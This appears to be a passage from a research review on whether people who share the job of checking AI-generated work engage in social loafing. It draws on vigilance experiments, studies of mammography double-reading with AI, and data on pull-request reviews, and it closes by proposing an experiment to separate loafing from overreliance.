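The prediction about error rates comes mainly from Cymek and Manzey's quality-control experiments, in which second checkers became less careful as they learned that their partner was seldom wrong. People who check a reliable AI have a similar experience. But rare errors may not be enough to cause loafing. Targets were rare in the letter search in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, and Cymek expected both members of a blinded pair to loaf, but neither did. People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they aren't loafing, so a low detection rate on accurate AI output isn't necessarily a sign of loafing.

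Harkins and Szymanski eliminated loafing by giving groups a standard, but people who check AI output rarely have one. Warning them that the AI makes mistakes can encourage them to look for errors, but they still don't know how many they should find. In the experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of those who received a warning later reported noticing errors, compared with 81.6% of the others. Among those who noticed errors, the average estimate of the AI's error rate was 24.4% with a warning and 20.5% without one, a difference that could be due to chance.

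Plausible errors could increase or reduce the effort people put into checking. People who realise the errors are hard to spot may work harder, as Harkins and Petty's students did on the doorknob task. Others may take fluent prose as a sign that little needs checking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that fluent language makes people more likely to accept AI advice, but found no study that had tested this directly.

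The same review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Expertise also gave limited protection in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which compared tutors with online participants on tutoring decisions. When an AI label was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the online participants 75.5%.

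These figures measure reliance on AI, not loafing. The evidence on loafing suggests that a checker's effort depends on how his ability compares with his partner's. When only the best score counted, Kerr and Bruun's more able participants worked harder and the less able ones reduced their effort. A specialist paired with a novice might therefore stay careful while the novice leaves the difficult errors to the specialist.

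Higher stakes should reduce loafing, since people work harder on pooled tasks when they care about the outcome. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a qualitative study of people working with AI agents, participants accepted output more readily when the stakes were low. They also adjusted their oversight to the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. However, organisations often respond to high stakes by adding checkers, which makes each person's work seem less necessary.

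The effect of duration depends partly on who sets the pace. Someone checking a document can stop early in a job of any length, just as Barefoot and colleagues' students gave up sooner on anagrams when they worked in a group. The evidence that loafing grows over time comes from students who worked for 20 hours without sleep, so it is weak evidence for what happens in a half-hour review of a report, or in half an hour of reviewing every day for a year.

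A document editor or code repository often records who approved something, but the name alone is not enough to evaluate that person's effort. A reviewer who reads every line and finds nothing leaves the same record as one who approves without reading. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) addresses a related problem, the bystander effect, in which each person is less likely to act when others could do so. Its researchers also monitored how long reviewers looked at each change, to guard against a new way of assigning reviews leading to rubber-stamping. Reading time is a better sign of effort than an approval, although a person can look at a page without taking it in.

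### When the laboratory results should transfer

Suppose three editors read the same AI-written briefing and type their corrections into one shared file. They duplicate each other's work, nobody can tell who missed what, and neither they nor their manager knows how many errors the briefing contained. In laboratory experiments, people loafed when their work was anonymous and redundant, and stopped when their group had a standard to judge its performance by. People monitoring automated systems also checked less when only their team's result counted. These findings don't depend on whether a person or a machine produced the work, so there is good reason to expect the editors to loaf.

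There is much less reason to expect loafing from a lawyer and an accountant who each sign their own assessment of an AI-written contract. Their task is complex, and Karau and Williams found no loafing on complex tasks, though they had only seven comparisons. Each may notice things the other could not, and a serious mistake could damage either one's reputation. They probably also care more about the result than a student cares about counting signals.

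Some of these reasons are stronger than others. Torka and colleagues expected the meaningfulness of a task to make a difference, but found that it did not. The lawyer's and accountant's separate expertise is a better reason, because unique contributions prevented loafing even among anonymous watchers. Their signatures should help if someone is likely to discover what each of them missed. Signing may have little effect if errors never come to light or if people blame the AI for them.

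The way an organisation arranges the checking may therefore matter more than whether an AI produced the work. The same lawyer and accountant would be in a situation more like that of the three editors if they both looked for every kind of error and submitted a single list.

### From watching displays to judging meaning

Many vigilance tasks ask people to notice a physical difference, such as a slightly longer line. Errors in AI output are more often errors of meaning, such as a reason that does not support its conclusion. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, tested vigilance on a task that depended on judgment rather than eyesight.

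Participants imagined they were cybersecurity officers. Every 1.5 seconds for 12 minutes, they saw four three-digit readings and pressed a key if they thought the readings showed malicious activity. Twenty percent of the displays did. Normal readings averaged 490 and malicious ones 510, both with a standard deviation of 20. Because the two ranges overlapped so much, participants could reach a *d′* of at most 1.0 using one reading, or 2.0 by averaging all four.

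Gyles and colleagues assumed that on each display a person either paid attention or lapsed and guessed. The probability of reporting malicious activity was then

*P*(yes) = (1 − *φ*) Φ[(*R* − *κ*)/*τ*] + *φπ*

where *R* is the average of the four readings, *κ* is the average at which the person starts reporting, *τ* is the size of the random error in his mental averaging, *φ* is the lapse rate and *π* is the chance of guessing "yes" during a lapse. The function Φ is the inverse of z and converts a position on the normal curve back into a proportion. An attentive person mostly makes mistakes when the average is close to his cutoff. A person who has lapsed makes them just as often on obvious displays, so the pattern of mistakes shows how much of the trouble comes from lapses.

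The researchers analysed 180 of their 200 participants. Between the first and last four minutes, the hit rate fell by only about one percentage point and the false-alarm rate by slightly less, and both changes could be due to chance. Estimates from the model suggested that lapses rose from 5% to 7% of displays, and that people became less likely to guess "yes" during them. The estimates also suggested that the random error in people's averaging fell from 8.7 to 8.0, which partly offset the increase in lapses and was enough to raise the *d′* of an attentive person from about 1.51 to 1.56.

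Other experiments with numbers produced different results. Gyles and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Claypoole and others in which the hit rate fell by about 35 points from the first six minutes to the second. They also cite 1984 work by Warm and others in which it fell by 10 points or more in several versions of the task. Signals made up at most 2% of the displays in the 2019 study and 10% in the 1984 work. The tasks differed in other ways too, but a judgment task does not guarantee steady performance, especially when signals are rare.

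Everyone in this experiment worked alone, so it doesn't test loafing. It shows that the vigilance decrement seen with sensory displays may be small or absent in a task that uses symbols. But averaging numbers is very different from judging an argument, and participants, unlike readers, could not go back to what they had already seen.

Gyles and colleagues excluded 20 people whose *d′* fell below 0.25 in any four-minute block, because they might have misunderstood or ignored the instructions. In a loafing study where some participants worked in groups, the same rule could remove the worst loafers and make the groups look more careful than they were.

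### People who share an AI's output

Few experiments have had several people work with the same AI output. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026), pairs of people held discussions that included a generative AI agent, using three interfaces called Roundtable, Peripheral and Breakout. Partners with stronger preferences reported less loafing with Roundtable than with either of the others, while those with more flexible preferences reported no significant difference. The study measured loafing by questionnaire, which is unreliable, and did not compare working in a pair with working alone.

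Matussek, Wendland and Hendriks (2026) concluded in *Generative AI as a Teammate* that AI does not inherently increase social loafing. Some participants left work to the AI, but most used it to extend and refine their own ideas. This is reassuring about idea generation, but someone can build enthusiastically on an AI's suggestions without checking whether they are true.

A study comparing groups with individuals would come closer to shared checking. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), on how to measure people's reliance on AI, cites one in which groups and individuals used AI to assess offenders' risk of reoffending. To find out whether any group member loafed, researchers would also need each member's own judgment.

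No published experiment appears to have asked people to check the same AI output and varied only whether their finds were pooled. Such an experiment would also have to account for the same AI suggestion misleading more than one person. In Dratsch's study, very experienced radiologists who saw a wrong suggestion gave the right rating 45.5% of the time. If two such readers made mistakes independently, at least one would be right about 70% of the time. If the suggestion tended to mislead both in the same cases, so that their mistakes had a correlation of 0.5, that would fall to 58%, even if neither reader loafed.

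### Reading mammograms in pairs

Breast screening would be a good place to look for loafing, because two people often read the same images. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a German programme in which two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently, then discuss the case with a head radiologist if either finds something suspicious. The researchers assigned an examination to the AI group if at least one of the two had used AI. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each case without seeing the AI's result, and either of them or the AI could refer it to a consensus meeting. Both designs can show how AI changes screening, but neither compares radiologists with and without a human partner.

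In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the second reader. Four radiologists each read mammograms from 220 women after either an AI or one of five other radiologists had marked them. The researchers randomly varied the type of first reader and, separately, whether the second reader knew which it was. Second readers could accept, dismiss or add marks, and their decision was final.

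The table counts each breast separately, which gives 1,760 paired readings.

| What the first reader did | Readings | What the second reader changed |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 52 | Found 20 |
| Marked a cancer | 316 | Dismissed 13 |
| Raised a false alarm | 394 | Removed 193 |
| Correctly marked nothing | 998 | Added 55 false alarms |

Second readers corrected almost half of the first readers' mistakes, but mostly by removing false alarms. They found 20 missed cancers and dismissed 13 that the AI had marked correctly, a net gain of only seven. Both readers missed another 32 cancers. Second readers missed 62% of unmarked cancers and 4% of marked ones. They may have searched less carefully outside the marks, or the unmarked cancers may have been harder to see. To find out which, the researchers would have needed some radiologists to read the same images without marks.

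After accounting for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had read first. Sossavi and colleagues interpret this as greater scrutiny of the AI. The AI's mistakes may instead have been easier to recognise. Second readers removed 63% of its false alarms about large, benign calcium deposits (macrocalcifications), but only 21% of those about benign masses.

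The researchers randomized whether second readers were told the first reader's identity, so the effect of revealing it is better evidence about scrutiny. Second readers made corrections in 19.1% of cases when they knew who had gone first and 13.6% when they didn't. In the abstract, the researchers attribute this increase to knowing that the first reader was an AI. But the percentages match 84 and 60 of the 440 examinations read under each condition, and about half of those examinations had a human first reader. The comparison therefore shows that second readers made more corrections when they knew the first reader's identity, but not that they did so specifically because it was an AI.

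The study provides little evidence that radiologists blindly accepted the AI's marks, but it doesn't isolate loafing, because every radiologist whose behaviour it analysed was checking after someone or something else. The readers also had unusual reason to stay alert because the sample contained 95 cancers in 220 women, whereas Sossavi and colleagues assumed a rate of 0.6% when they estimated results for ordinary screening.

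### What pull-request totals leave out

Programmers propose code changes as pull requests, which colleagues can review before merging them into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that had set a target in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. By April 2026, active developers were submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed earlier changes fell slightly.

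Those figures might suggest that reviewers had kept up, but the way they reviewed had changed.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with comments | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comments | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

Among the pull requests that a person reviewed, the share with comments fell from about 44% to 31%.

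A merge rate can't show how carefully people reviewed. Changes are merged after reviewers approve them, so the rate rises when the code is good and also when a reviewer approves everything. Reversals depend on someone later noticing a defect and choosing to undo the whole change instead of fixing it. They also reflect the combined work of the author, the automated tests and all the reviewers. Suppose human reviewers catch 60% of defects at first, and later catch only 20% while an automated reviewer independently catches 50%. Together they still catch 60%, so the reversal rate need not change, even though the human reviewers find only a third as many defects as before.

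Even the fall in comments does not establish that reviewers were loafing, because they may have been working as hard as before with less time for each change. Pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled, and the typical reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month while making about twice as many silent approvals as before. AI-labelled pull requests also received about 9% more human comments than comparable ones and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision. He and colleagues acknowledge that their quality measures miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems.

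Studies of other projects also give mixed results. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people took 11.8% more rounds to review AI-generated code than human-written code. The same paper cites evidence that many AI-generated pull requests receive no review at all. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, contributors closed most pull requests co-written by a person and an AI without an explicit review. An author who expects no review has no partner to rely on, so poor checking in these projects would not be social loafing.

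### Separating loafing from overreliance

An experimenter could separate loafing from overreliance by independently varying whether participants have a human co-checker and the stated source of the work. Participants would be qualified to judge the material, such as editors checking factual reports against source documents. Everyone would read the same reports, into which the experimenter had inserted 40 errors. Half would believe that an AI had written the reports and half that a person had.

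Within each half, some participants would hear that they were the only checker. The rest would hear that a colleague of similar ability was checking the same reports separately, and that the editor would see only the pair's merged list. Participants would not see a partner's marks, so a partner's good record could not make them complacent. The experimenter would record the errors each participant found, their false alarms and the time they spent on each page.

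The table gives invented hit rates for four possible outcomes.

| | Human source, alone | Human source, co-checker | AI source, alone | AI source, co-checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliance only | 70% | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Loafing only | 70% | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| Both, independently | 70% | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Loafing only on AI work | 70% | 70% | 70% | 60% |

The experimenter would need the two columns for the human source to tell whether people loafed more on AI work than on other work, and the two for people working alone to avoid mistaking overreliance for loafing. Individual records would also let him combine any two people's finds afterwards. Even the pairs in the third row could do better than one careful person, since each pair would find 75% of the errors if its members' misses were independent.

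People may also check AI work more carefully than human work. In *Human or machine?*, a study of people revising translations, texts labelled as AI work averaged 12.35 out of 15 for quality, compared with 13.67 for texts labelled as human. People also made more revisions to the AI-labelled texts (7.48 against 6.35). More revisions could mean better checking or more unnecessary changes, so the experiment needs a record of false alarms. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) also used randomly assigned labels to study oversight of AI, in education.

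The first few reports should contain no errors, whatever their stated source, because people may become overreliant only after seeing that a source is usually right. Some of the seeded errors should be too obvious for an attentive reader to miss. If people with a co-checker missed these as well as subtle errors, they had probably stopped paying attention some of the time, as in Gyles and colleagues' model. If they missed only subtle errors, they may have been reading less closely or leaving doubtful cases to their partner, and their false alarms would help show which.

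In this design, a co-checker makes a person's work both less necessary and harder to evaluate. The experimenter could add a group who had a co-checker but expected to be scored individually. If this group checked as carefully as people working alone, the lack of individual evaluation would explain the loafing better than the fact that someone else was checking the same work.

The number of participants needed depends on the question. Suppose people's hit rates have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points and a co-checker lowers them by 5 points. An experiment with about 180 people, divided equally among the four main conditions, would have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. It would need about 720 people to have the same chance of detecting a drop that is 5 points larger for AI work than for human work.
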